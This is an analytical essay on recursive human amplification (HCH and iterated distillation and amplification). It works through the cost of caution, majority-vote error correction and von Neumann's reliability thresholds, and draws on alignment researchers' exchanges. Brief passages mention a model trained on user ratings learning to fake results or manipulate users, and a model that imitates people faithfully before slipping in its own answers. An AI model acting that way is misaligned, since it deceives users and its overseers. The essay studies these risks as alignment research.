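# Cost limits and capability limits in recursive human amplification

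## Recursive amplification and the dispute over what limits it

Recursive amplification is a family of proposals for training AI systems to do work that no single person could do or check. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to many helpers and combines their answers. Engineers then train a model to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses that model as the helper for harder questions. Paul Christiano, who worked on the idea at OpenAI, published its main components starting in 2016.

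People misunderstand instructions and overlook things, so a scheme that relies on a very large arrangement of people, or of models that imitate people, can go wrong in many places. Defenders answer that the overseer (the person or team whose judgment the scheme extends) can assign several helpers to the same question, have reviewers check the answers, and order fresh attempts where the reviewers find fault. They argue that these precautions make the scheme more expensive by a roughly constant factor. Critics answer that people cannot divide many problems into parts, and often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, so no budget would make the scheme work. Researchers should look for cheaper checks if cost is the obstacle, but money spent on checks is mostly wasted if the obstacle is the overseer's own ability.

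### Why people cannot grade work beyond their own ability

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how good each output is. In Go, a program can compute the signal from the final score. For labelling photographs or driving a car, a person supplies it, either by demonstrating the task or by judging the system's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither source works. The paper calls these tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One person cannot do such a task, or take in enough of the material to judge someone else's attempt.

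Suppose a transit authority wants a model that compares two designs for a city's network. If people grade the comparisons, the model learns to imitate people's opinions about transit designs, which may be far from the best available. If the authority waits to see how the networks perform, each data point takes ten years to arrive. The usual alternative is to grade something easier to measure that usually tracks the real goal, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warned that training a system hard on reported satisfaction may teach it to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A grader who cannot tell good work from work that only looks good will reward both, and the second is often easier to produce.

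Amplification is an attempt to build a better grader by giving the same person helpers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) makes two assumptions about people. The first is that a person given a piece of a task can identify its smaller components. To defend a set of servers and routers, for instance, a person might consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Dividing a problem into parts that different helpers can solve separately is called factoring. The second assumption is that a person can do the smallest pieces, such as telling whether one line in a log file is suspicious. Much of the dispute is over the first assumption and another that is not stated in the announcement, that the person can tell when a helper has done a component badly.

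### One question through an HCH tree

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised form of the scheme and needs no training. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. The result is a tree, with Hugh at the top, the copies he consults below him, and the copies they consult below them.

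*Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) illustrates a single step of the process with the top-level question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. Hugh does not know, so he sends three questions down the tree: how does one measure solubility, how much salt will dissolve in a litre of water, and how much sugar will? The first copy replies that one measures how much of the substance a fixed quantity of water can take up, the second replies 360 grams, and the third replies 2 kilograms. Hugh compares the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. None of the copies needed to see the original question, and Hugh did not need to know either figure beforehand.

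A copy who cannot answer outright does what Hugh did. Vaniver, commenting on paulfchristiano's HCH post, gave the example of a mathematical conjecture. The person at the top could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he sends each lemma to a copy. The copy working on A needs Aa, Ab and Ac, so he sends those down too. The copy who receives Aa sees a proof and writes it out. Copies send back proofs, disproofs or admissions of failure, and each person who receives them either reaches a conclusion or sends down more questions. Copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times because they have no contact.

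The process stops if Hugh answers what he can and makes every question he passes on smaller than the one he received. If he passes every question on unchanged, the chain of Hughs is endless and none of them does any work. If questions go round in circles, the definition does not determine a single answer. When another commenter raised this, paulfchristiano agreed that a whole class of outcomes would then satisfy the definition, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

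### One round of IDA

Nobody can build HCH, since nobody has a supply of identical people. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) replaces those people with a model. Amplification lets an overseer use many copies of a weaker system to answer questions that neither could answer alone. Distillation then trains one fast model to reproduce the answers of that slow arrangement. Christiano and colleagues write H for the overseer, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for H working with several copies of X.

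In the version that they implemented, a round has four parts, which in practice run side by side:

1. H receives a question, say the one about salt and sugar. H writes a subquestion, X answers it, H writes the next one in the light of that answer, and so on for a fixed number of subquestions. H then writes the final answer. The system stores the whole transcript.
2. Engineers train a second model, H′, on these transcripts. Its job is to predict what H did: which subquestions H asked, and what H concluded from the replies.
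3. H′ takes H's place. Together H′ and X answer a large number of fresh questions, and the system stores each question with its final answer.
4. Engineers train X on those pairs. The input is the bare question and the target is the final answer, so X learns to produce "sugar" without going through any subquestions.

The human contribution is small. H supplies examples of how to divide a question and weigh the replies, and H′ applies these to many more questions than H would have time for. Nobody supplies ground truth, the known correct answers to score against. The way H puts the parts together implicitly defines a good answer. For a transit system, this includes value judgments about which risks to accept and whose journeys matter.

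At the start, X answers at random and is no help. H can still answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers, so it can then help H with slightly harder questions. For example, in one test task the context is a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items, and the question is where a given item ends up after the shuffle is applied *k* times. To find the item's place after 2*k* shuffles, H asks X for its place after *k*, then asks the same question again starting from the new position. H can work out two or three shuffles alone. Once X has learned those, the pair can manage four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

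On this and four other toy tasks, X was at worst modestly slower to learn than a model trained on the correct answers. But in all five, H was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues said the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks. On that question, they argued that teams of people often outperform individuals, and that a team of copies has an easier job than a human team because the copies can work one after another, have no office politics, and need not collaborate efficiently. Even if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, X can still learn from them.

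### How HCH differs from IDA

If all goes well, repeated rounds of IDA produce a model that approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H. HCH is the idealized version of that team, in which every copy is exactly H and the tree of copies can be as wide and as deep as they like. In IDA, each round takes resources and divides a question only one level deep, and the helper is a model that imitates the team imperfectly. paulfchristiano defined a buildable version of HCH around a prediction algorithm and noted that it could be no more capable than that algorithm. The model trained by IDA may also reach its answers very differently from the tree, since training keeps the answers and discards the subquestions.

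A failure of HCH counts against IDA, but a success of HCH would leave IDA unproven. paulfchristiano considered what happens if one starts from a policy that does nothing and amplifies it repeatedly, without the training. Each step is a larger arrangement of copies of H, which is easy to describe but exponentially expensive to run. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence settles on a limit very similar to HCH. If nobody can find a way for copies of H to do a task together, then nobody can find an amplification procedure that does it either. Even if the copies can do the task, IDA might still fail because the training costs too much or the model loses what the tree had worked out.

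### Cost limits and capability limits

Let *S*(*b*) be how well a scheme does at a task, such as the share of questions it gets right, when the overseer uses a budget *b* as well as they can. Let *r* be the level the task requires. The scheme falls short at its present budget when *S*(*b*) is below *r*. The shortfall is a cost limit if *S* reaches *r* at some larger budget, and a capability limit if *S* stays below *r* at every budget.

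Here are two schemes with invented numbers, for a task that requires 90 per cent:

| Budget, as a multiple of the present one | Success under a cost limit | Success under a capability limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% |
| 9 | 90% | 71% |
| 99 | 99% | 75% |

At the present budget, nobody could tell these schemes apart by their scores. Quadrupling the budget helps both, and a developer who saw only the rise from 50 to 67 per cent might well decide to keep spending. The first scheme reaches the required level at nine times the present budget, while the second levels off below it, at about 75 per cent. To tell which curve a scheme follows, one has to vary the budget or understand where the errors come from. A report that a large organisation handled a hard problem badly, without further detail, is compatible with either curve.

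The definitions depend on what the budget covers. It covers more copies, more rounds and more checking, all with the same overseer. If it also covered a wiser overseer, almost any capability limit would count as a cost limit. Thinking time is harder to classify. In the comments on the HCH post, for example, cousin_it asked what the tree could do if each person had one day and ten questions to the level below, with ten levels in all (about 1.1 billion person-days). paulfchristiano thought it could do something roughly like starting without calculus and arriving at general relativity, at least if people could also pass along references to other parts of the tree. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it pointed out that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

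If the task needs someone who is fluent, adding levels to the tree will not help, because each person at every level has only one day. Giving each person a year might help. The same shortfall would then be a capability limit for a tree where each person has a day and a cost limit for a tree where each person has a year, so any claim about which limit applies has to specify how much time each person gets.

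paulfchristiano described a formal relative of the capability limit, which he called an obstruction. An obstruction is a division of all the policies (rules for turning inputs into outputs) that a developer could run efficiently into a lower and an upper group, such that amplification can never turn a policy in the lower group into one at least as good as a policy in the upper group. A scheme that starts in the lower group therefore stays there through any number of rounds. In his set-up each amplification has a fixed time limit, which he set at one day, so an obstruction too holds only for a given time limit.

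Cost limits and capability limits are easy to confuse. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, includes both heavy computing costs and tasks that do not break down into simpler parts in a single list of criticisms of IDA. More money deals with the first problem, but the two sides disagree about whether it deals with the second.

### The exchange of December 2021

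Alignment researcher John Wentworth set out his research priorities in a December 2021 post, "The Plan". In passing, he described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy that would fail in basically the same ways and for the same reasons as real bureaucracies. Joe Collman asked him in the comments to elaborate, and the two then framed the dispute in terms of efficiency and capability.

Collman agreed with most of Wentworth's account of why bureaucracies fail. But he argued that if H is capable, well-calibrated and cautious, the account mostly shows that HCH would be inefficient. He thought this mattered little, because HCH was not designed to be efficient and could spend more than 99 per cent of its time on robustness. He added that with distillation, caution need only multiply human training time by a constant.

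Wentworth replied that this is "a capability thing, not just an efficiency thing". He argued that good ways of dividing a problem are scarce, and that an overseer who cannot tell real expertise from prestigious fakery will not overcome that limitation by delegating the choice.

Collman expected the cautious scheme's curve to keep climbing, and Wentworth expected it to flatten. Collman was not sure, however, that HCH could solve every kind of problem. Where it could not, he saw no strong reason to expect a wrong or misaligned answer rather than an admission of its limits with some helpful suggestions. He therefore left room for a capability limit if success means solving the problem, but was more confident that the scheme would succeed if success only means not misleading the person who asked.

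He also conceded that his case is weaker for IDA than for HCH. He thought it much more plausible that the necessary caution would make training uncompetitive than that a thoroughly cautious HCH would go wrong, so he considered the bureaucracy objection a better argument against IDA. He would have HCH tackle a hard question with something like a scientific community, in which many teams try different approaches and others criticise the results. Ιn IDA, structures that elaborate would be too expensive, and he said he was less clear about the argument as applied to IDA. IDA is also the version that somebody might actually train, and a developer whose competitors train for a fraction of the price may never get to run the cautious version, even if cost is its only problem.

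## Working out what caution costs, with and without distillation

Collman's claim that caution need only multiply human training time by a constant depends on distillation. Without distillation, the same precautions can multiply the work required by billions. A short calculation shows why, using four quantities: the number of subquestions each person asks (*b*), the number of levels below the person at the top (*d*), the number of times the scheme does each piece of work (*r*), and the number of answers that engineers train on in each round (*N*).

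Repetition represents every kind of caution here. A reviewer who spends as long on an answer as its author did adds as much work as a second attempt, so one author with nine such reviewers also gives *r* = 10. Ten is only a convenient figure, and the number of repetitions needed for reliability is a separate question.

### The price in an explicit tree

In a tree with no caution, the person at the top asks *b* questions, each copy who receives one asks *b* more, and after *d* levels there are *b*^*d* copies at the bottom. With two questions each and ten levels, there are 1,024 copies at the bottom and 2,047 people in all. If everyone works for a day, the bottom level does about 2.8 years of work.

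Now suppose that each person puts every subquestion to ten copies and compares the replies, and that each copy does the same with its own subquestions. Each person then creates *rb* = 20 tasks on the level below, so the bottom level contains (*rb*)^*d* = 20^10 tasks, or about ten trillion. Dividing by the original *b*^*d* gives an overhead multiplier of *r*^*d* = 10^10, or ten billion. At one day per task, the bottom level requires 28 billion years of work. Everyone alive today, working every day, would need about three and a half years to finish it.

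The overseer could arrange ten repetitions with less work by running the whole tree ten times and comparing the final answers, which only multiplies the work by ten. But if each of the 2,047 people makes a mistake one time in a hundred, and any single mistake spoils the result, a run has no mistakes about once in a billion. Ten runs would almost certainly produce ten spoiled answers, so the checking has to happen inside the tree, before anyone passes a mistake upwards.

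The ten copies working on a question can also reduce the total work by sharing one set of replies to its subquestions. The scheme then does every piece of work ten times but asks no extra subquestions, so the multiplier is again ten, even without distillation. But all ten copies work from the same division of the question, and if it leaves something out, all ten probably will too. The scientific community that Collman had in mind could not share replies this way, since a team with its own approach needs its own subquestions. So the multiplier in an explicit tree lies between *r* and *r*^*d*, and is closer to *r*^*d* when the repetitions are more independent.

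### The price with distillation

In IDA, the model approximates the tree, and nobody builds it. Each round adds a level to the approximated tree, as Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, explained in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* (2019). After one round of amplification, a person can delegate to models that imitate a person. After a second, the person can delegate to models that imitate a person who could delegate. Approximating a tree of depth *d* therefore takes *d* rounds.

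In each round, the scheme produces *N* answers to train the next model. For each answer, the overseer, or the model that stands in for the overseer, divides the question and sends each part to the previous round's model. Each part takes one call to that model, however deep the tree it approximates. With caution, the scheme makes *r* attempts at each answer and keeps one. Over *d* rounds, this takes about *d* × *N* × *r* attempts, compared with *d* × *N* without caution, so the overhead multiplier is *r*.

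Take the same ten levels, two subquestions and ten repetitions, and suppose that engineers train on 100,000 answers in each round:

| | Without caution | With tenfold caution | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit tree, bottom level, for one question | 1,024 | about 10 trillion | 10 billion |
| Distillation, attempts over ten rounds | 1 million | 10 million | 10 |

Without caution, the tree is cheaper for a single question, and distillation becomes cheaper once the developer wants more than about a thousand answers. With caution, distillation is a million times cheaper even for one question, and it also leaves the developer with a model that can answer others.

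The multiplier stays at ten because the scheme applies each round's caution only once. The ten attempts made in round three determine what the model learns in that round, and in round four that model answers each subquestion with one call. Asking every subquestion ten times within each attempt as well would multiply the number of calls by a hundred at any depth. A customer's question to the finished model also takes one call, unless the customer wants further checks.

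### Human time and computation

Human time and machine time add up separately. Suppose the overseer writes 500 worked examples in each round, showing how to divide a question and weigh the replies, and each example takes fifteen minutes. Ten rounds take 1,250 hours. If caution makes every example take ten times as long, because the overseer now compares several attempts and writes criticisms of them, the total is 12,500 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. Several people could share that work, and a large company could easily afford their salaries. The stand-in model then applies the same cautious procedure to the 100,000 questions in each round, which takes machine time but no further human time.

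Shah once guessed that Christiano would defend IDA by arguing, roughly, that the extra human effort could cost a small fraction of what a developer already spends on reinforcement learning (training by reward), provided that the system can learn from a modest amount of human feedback. Shah also said the comparison was hard to predict for other training methods, such as the one used for language models.

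The computing bill has a part that caution multiplies and a part that it leaves alone. Producing the answers takes ten times as many attempts. Training the next model on them costs the same as before, because ten attempts still yield one answer to train on. A developer who starts from a general language model has also paid for that model already, and caution in the later rounds does not make it dearer. If *s* is the share of the original bill that goes on work the scheme will repeat, the multiplier on the whole bill is

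*k* = 1 + *s*(*r* − 1).

If a quarter of the bill goes on producing answers, tenfold caution multiplies the whole bill by 3.25. If a twentieth does, the factor is 1.45. The bill rises about tenfold only if nearly all the money goes on producing answers. A developer therefore has to know *s*, the share spent on producing answers, to tell whether tenfold caution would add a modest amount to the bill or a ruinous one.

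Ten attempts can run at once if the developer has the machines, so caution need not multiply the elapsed time by ten. Criticism takes somewhat longer, because a reviewer has to wait for something to review.

### When the multiplier stops being constant

The calculation assumes that *r* is the same in every round, that the cautious scheme needs no more rounds or training answers than the careless one, and that each model faithfully reproduces the answers it learned from. The last assumption is a large one, and it is harder to vary than the others.

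Questions in later rounds are harder, and mistakes in the answers may be harder to spot, so the overseer may want more checks as training goes on. The total cost is then *N* times the sum of the repetitions in each round, and the multiplier is their average. How bad this is depends on how fast they grow:

| Repetitions per answer, starting from 10 | Multiplier after 10 rounds | Multiplier after 100 rounds |
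|---|---|---|
| No growth | 10 | 10 |
| Ten more each round | 55 | 505 |
| A tenth more each round | 16 | about 13,800 |
| Twice as many each round | about 1,020 | about 10^29 |

Growth of a tenth per round would be hard to notice in a short trial. Over ten rounds it raises the multiplier from 10 to 16, and most developers who could afford 10 could also afford 16. Over a hundred rounds it makes the scheme hopelessly expensive. A developer who measured the cost of caution in the first few rounds and found it steady to within a few per cent would still know little about the cost at round eighty.

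The number of rounds a scheme needs therefore matters. Shah once described amplification, in its simplest form, as letting a person think for twice as long. Ten doublings turn one day into 2.8 years, and thirteen turn it into 22 years. He hoped 22 years was an upper bound on the time he would need to match another person's answers to questions in that person's own subject. If short pieces of work by many copies add up to one person thinking for a long time, ten or fifteen rounds would achieve a lot, and slow growth in *r* would do little harm. A scheme that needed a hundred rounds would require *r* to stay almost constant.

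Caution might also add rounds. In Shah's illustration of IDA, which uses made-up levels of ability, a person amplifies a model from level 4 to level 8, and distillation brings it down to 7, a gain of three levels per round. An overseer who refuses to rely on doubtful replies might gain only half as much each round. The scheme would then need twice as many rounds to reach the same level, and the multiplier on the attempts would be 2*r*, or twenty instead of ten.

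By contrast, if later rounds need more training answers, *N*, because the questions are more varied, the total cost of both schemes rises but the ratio between their costs does not change. If *N* doubled every round, ten rounds would take 1,023 times the first round's answers, compared with ten times if *N* stayed constant. A hundred rounds would take about 10^30 times the first round's answers, which would be unaffordable with or without caution. Distillation avoids the exponential cost of the tree only if the number of examples a model needs does not itself grow exponentially.

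*N*, the number of training examples, affects the overhead multiplier when caution changes *N*. A cautious answer may draw on considerations that are harder for a model to learn, so the cautious scheme might need three times as many examples, and tenfold repetition would then multiply the cost by thirty. Caution could also reduce *N*, because the model may need fewer answers if they contain fewer mistakes, and this would offset part of the cost of caution. Shah described a trade-off between generating better answers to learn from and training on more of them, and expected a mixture of the two to be much cheaper than relying on quantity.

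### Shah's hundred rounds

Shah took the exponential furthest when he argued with Wentworth about why HCH might succeed where human bureaucracies fail. He said that after a hundred rounds in which each agent can ask two subquestions, the model approximates a bureaucracy of 2^100 agents, or about 1.3 × 10^30. He thought an organisation so much larger than any human one could use strategies that smaller ones cannot.

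Tenfold caution inside such a tree, with every repetition generating its own subquestions, would take 20^100 pieces of work at the bottom level, which is 10^100 times as many as without caution. With distillation and 100,000 training answers per round, the plain scheme takes 10 million attempts and the cautious one takes 100 million. If the assumptions hold, a developer can therefore have tenfold caution at every level of a 2^100-agent bureaucracy by making ten times as many attempts.

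The result may still not be worth having, and Shah expected the approximation to be relatively bad. Wentworth replied that, as far as anyone can observe, the problems of bureaucracies get worse as they grow. He said the hope that this reverses at some enormous size could support almost any proposal, so it would need some further reason behind it. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group of people with fifteen minutes apiece does at least slightly better than the smaller group before it. The cost calculation shows only that the extra levels are cheap per agent, so a developer could pay for a hundred rounds and get no improvement.

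### What multiplier a developer could afford

A constant multiplier can still be too large. In 2018 Christiano discussed the point in writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubted that the scheme could work at all. They started with a precaution that takes more computation than asking ten copies the same question.

The worry was that a model powerful enough to imitate people might do so faithfully for a while and then slip in answers of its own. Yudkowsky described a remedy that he believed Christiano had proposed earlier. Engineers train a million different predictors, enough that at least one should be honestly trying to predict what the person would do. When the predictions differ, they ask a real person and discard the predictors that were wrong. As Yudkowsky understood it, running a million predictors instead of one carried a millionfold performance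 penalty.

Christiano agreed that a developer could not succeed with a millionfold slowdown. He said the ensemble was one of three techniques he had listed and had never been a necessary part of the plan. Representing the million predictors implicitly inside a single model was one possible way to reduce the slowdown, but he had since become quite pessimistic about training such an implicit ensemble. He put more hope in verifying models and understanding their internal workings.

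Yudkowsky then said that a scheme of this kind would interest him in practice if, among several other conditions, the slowdown was more like 20 to 1 than 1,000,000 to 1, because he did not think any project would have a millionfold advantage over its rivals. Christiano was stricter, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

Christiano, who invented the scheme, set a tighter cost limit than Yudkowsky did, though neither derived his number. They may have differed partly because they wanted different things from the scheme. Christiano wanted a method that developers would use in place of ordinary training, and few would if it cost much more. Yudkowsky was asking whether the scheme could produce a system capable of one decisive act before somebody else built a dangerous system, and a project with a long lead might manage that at twenty times the cost.

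Christiano worried far less than Yudkowsky about how much human time would be needed. Yudkowsky estimated that weeding out bad predictors could take 14 million samples, perhaps for each bad predictor. Each sample was a person thinking for a day, so the total would be about 38,000 years of thought. He did not believe that good, trustworthy governments would run complicated schemes with millions of people, and he thought that finding even 100 people trustworthy enough to take part was a lot to ask. Christiano's best guess was that a small fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, but he added that needing a million people would not be a dealbreaker. He could therefore tolerate needing a million people but not a tenfold slowdown, a difference that a single multiplier covering both would hide.

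These limits apply to the whole slowdown, so all the precautions together have to fit within them. If tenfold repetition applies to the whole training bill, it uses up all of Christiano's allowance and half of Yudkowsky's before the developer has spent anything on verification. Collman remarks that HCH can spend more than 99 per cent of its time on robustness. If 99 per cent of the work is caution, the scheme costs a hundred times as much as it would without caution. That is five times Yudkowsky's limit and ten times the figure that Christiano thought almost hopeless. Cost does not matter for HCH, but on these figures IDA would far exceed both limits.

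### Turning overhead into delay

A cost ratio means little by itself to a developer who is worried about rivals. It is easier to judge as a delay. Training gets more efficient every year, so a result that costs ten times too much today will cost the right amount later. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with a fixed budget can afford a multiplier of *k* once *g*^*t* = *k*, which gives

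*t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

Here are the delays for two assumed rates, a threefold and a sixfold gain each year:

| Multiplier on the whole bill | Delay at *g* = 3 | Delay at *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 (tenfold caution on a twentieth of the bill) | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| 3.25 (tenfold caution on a quarter of the bill) | 1.1 years | 8 months |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
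| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 12.6 years | 7.7 years |

The gap between Yudkowsky's 20 to 1 and Christiano's 10 to 1 comes to between five and eight months. They mainly disagreed about whether the scheme would work, and the exact size of the allowance matters much less. Applying tenfold caution to the whole bill instead of a twentieth of it makes a difference of more than a year at either rate. A developer would do better to find out where the money goes than to argue about whether ten or twenty is too many.

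The conversion assumes that the cautious developer has the same budget as its rivals, learns of their improvements as soon as they do, and gains as much from them. If rivals keep their best methods secret, the delay is longer. If an improvement makes ordinary training cheaper but not the repeated attempts, the multiplier goes up. A developer who can spend *k* times as much has no delay.

The delay also persists for as long as caution requires ten times as much computation. A developer who is two years behind stays two years behind, because rivals also use each year's gains. A high *g* is therefore less comforting than the table suggests. At sixfold growth a year, the cautious developer waits a shorter time, but its rivals advance further in each month of the wait, and at either rate they always have ten times as much effective computation.

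### How fast training becomes more efficient

*g* is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two meanings of algorithmic progress: the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability, and the rise in the capability achievable with a given amount of computation. The conversion into delay uses the fall in computation. The rise in capability would instead give how much weaker the cautious developer's model is on the day that both models come out. The paper checks its estimates against individual cases in which a later model matches an earlier one's capability with less computation. But it had too little data on starting models of very different sizes to tell whether progress is faster for large models than for small ones.

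*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a 2024 estimate, that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over a decade, with the gains its own small-scale experiments can account for. The 2024 estimate works out to about 2.7 times a year, close to the lower of the two assumed rates. The researchers trained small models with and without the period's innovations. All the innovations they tested gave a combined gain of only about 7.9 times, at the performance level of a model trained with 10^15 arithmetic operations. At 10^16 operations, they suggest, a decade's progress may have been as little as 20 times, or about 1.35 times a year.

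If algorithms become 2.7 times more efficient each year, they offset a tenfold overhead in 2.3 years, but at 1.35 times a year this takes 7.7 years. The 1.35 figure comes from models far smaller than those a leading developer would train, so it is a poor guide to the delay at the frontier. It is more relevant to researchers who test cautious schemes on small models, since they cannot count on better algorithms to offset a tenfold overhead soon.

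Better hardware shortens the wait, and the formula can account for it if *g* is the fall in total cost. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, gives a 32-fold improvement over a decade. Multiplying both estimates by that factor shortens the delay for a tenfold overhead to 1.7 years in one case and 3.6 in the other.

A steady yearly rate is also a simplification. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 72 per cent of the gain at the computing budgets of 2023 came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, and the transformer is the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better rule for dividing a computing budget between the size of the model and the amount of training text. If progress comes mainly from a few large changes like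 these, the average rate gives little idea of whether a developer who is ten times too expensive would catch up within months or wait many years for the next change.

By the same formula, a developer who is *L* years ahead can afford a cost multiplier of *g*^*L* before rivals catch up. A six-month lead covers a factor of 1.7 at the threefold rate and 2.4 at the sixfold rate. Either is more than enough for caution that makes a twentieth of the training bill ten times as expensive. Making the whole bill ten times as expensive takes a lead of at least a year and a quarter.

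## Checking that redundancy removes errors

A developer with the budget for ten attempts at every answer still has to check that ten attempts produce fewer errors than one. A majority vote can correct a mistake made by one helper out of ten, but if all ten misread the question in the same way, the extra attempts add cost without correcting the error.

### What a majority vote can remove

Take a question with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Three copies answer it independently, and each is wrong with probability *e*. A majority vote fails if two or three copies are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) and all three with probability *e*³, so the vote fails with probability

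3*e*² − 2*e*³.

At *e* = 0.05, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 0.7 per cent of the time, about a seventh of a single copy's error rate. The gain matters most when decisions come in a chain and one wrong decision spoils the result. A chain of ten fails 40 per cent of the time if a single copy makes each decision, and about 7 per cent if three copies vote on each.

At *e* = 0.6, the vote fails 65 per cent of the time, so three copies do worse than one. Five copies fail 68 per cent of the time, and a very large number would almost always choose the wrong answer. Voting makes the copies' more likely answer even more likely to be chosen, so with two possible answers it reduces errors only when each copy's error rate is below one half.

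If there are many possible wrong answers, voting can work even when most copies are wrong. A copy that is right 40 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over twenty wrong answers gives each wrong answer only 3 per cent of the time, so the right answer comes out ahead in a large enough vote.

In the cost calculation, a tree of 2,047 people who each err one time in a hundred finishes without a mistake about once in a billion runs. If three copies vote on every piece of work, the chance of a run without mistakes rises to 54 per cent, and with five copies it rises to 98 per cent.

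### Longer tasks need only a few more votes

At *e* = 0.05, going from three copies to five cuts the failure rate of a single decision from 0.7 to 0.12 per cent, and seven copies cut it to 0.02 per cent. Each extra pair of copies divides the failure rate by about six, which roughly offsets a sixfold increase in the number of steps. The number of copies needed for each step therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

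Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, worked this out for a slightly different rule, under which the system keeps asking for answers until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other. If there are two candidate answers, the right one wins a step with probability 1/(1 + (*e*/(1 − *e*))^*k*). To get through *s* steps without an error with probability *t*, the lead *k* has to be at least

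ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln(*e*/(1 − *e*)).

Here is the average number of votes per step that this rule takes for a 95 per cent chance of a faultless run:

| Error rate of one copy | Votes per step, 10 steps | Votes per step, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 7 |
| 40% | 64 | 210 |
| 49% | about 6,500 | 21,000 |
| 60% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Increasing the number of steps from ten to a million multiplies the votes needed by only three or a little more, but raising the error rate from 5 per cent to 49 per cent multiplies them by about three thousand. The developer faces a cost limit that hardly anyone could afford to overcome when the error rate is just below one half, and a capability limit when it is above one half.

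### Errors that every copy makes

All of this assumes that the copies err independently. Copies of the same person share that person's beliefs, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Voting helps with slips of attention, but if Wentworth's overseer mistakes prestigious fakery for expertise, every copy is liable to make the same mistake.

Suppose that in 1 per cent of decisions every copy makes the same mistake, and that in the rest each copy still errs independently 5 per cent of the time. A chain of ten decisions then fails this often:

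| Copies voting on each decision | All errors independent | With the shared 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% |
| 3 | 7% | 16% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 9.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 9.6% |

Going from one copy to three helps a great deal in both columns, so a developer who stopped there would have no reason to suspect a floor on the failure rate. Beyond seven copies, adding more helps very little. The floor also rises with the length of the task. It is 63 per cent for a hundred decisions, and with 2,047 pieces of work the chance of a faultless run is back to one in a billion, however many copies vote.

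Correlated errors put a floor under the majority's error rate only in some cases, which a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) identifies. Let *p* be the chance that a copy answers a question correctly, given everything the copies share, such as the question's wording and their training. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that *p* is below one half. If a confusing question raises every copy's error rate from 5 to 40 per cent, their errors are correlated, but enough votes will still settle it correctly. If it raises the rate to 60 per cent, more votes make the wrong answer more likely. So a developer who knows only that errors are correlated can't tell whether they face a cost limit or a capability limit.

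### Von Neumann's thresholds

The idea of an error threshold comes from early computing. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that he published in 1956, asked how a machine could compute reliably if all its parts sometimes failed. In his model the device that takes the vote is one of those parts, and it fails with probability ε. If its three inputs should all agree, and each is independently wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability

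ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

He then considered a series of such votes. If ε is below one sixth, the error rate settles a little above ε. Parts that fail 8 per cent of the time give a final error rate of about 10 per cent. If ε is one sixth or more, the error rate drifts to one half, and the output carries no information about the input. The error rate never drops below ε, because no later device corrects the errors of the last one. In recursive amplification, the person who compares the replies at the top also makes mistakes, and ordering more replies does not remove them.

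Most parts of a machine combine inputs that are meant to differ rather than taking a vote, so errors add up and the output can be wrong with probability ε + 3η. Amplification also mixes voting with combining different inputs. When an overseer combines the answers to three different subquestions, one bad answer may spoil the result. If all three answers are to the same subquestion, the overseer has a chance to catch the bad one.

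Von Neumann's first design for a complete machine alternated the two operations. It worked only if each part failed less than 0.73 per cent of the time, and it needed roughly three times as many parts for each additional step in the longest chain of operations. A chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 parts, which he estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe. The same exponential growth makes independent repetition in an explicit tree require so much computation.

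His second design replaced each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle meant "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires carried a signal and "no" if at most 7 per cent did. This design could tolerate parts that failed up to 1.07 per cent of the time, and the bundles had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, whose parts failed 0.5 per cent of the time, he calculated that running eight hours between errors would require bundles of 14,000 wires. Bundles a quarter larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. He considered bundles of this size impractical with the technology of the time, even though the parts failed less than half as often as the design could tolerate.

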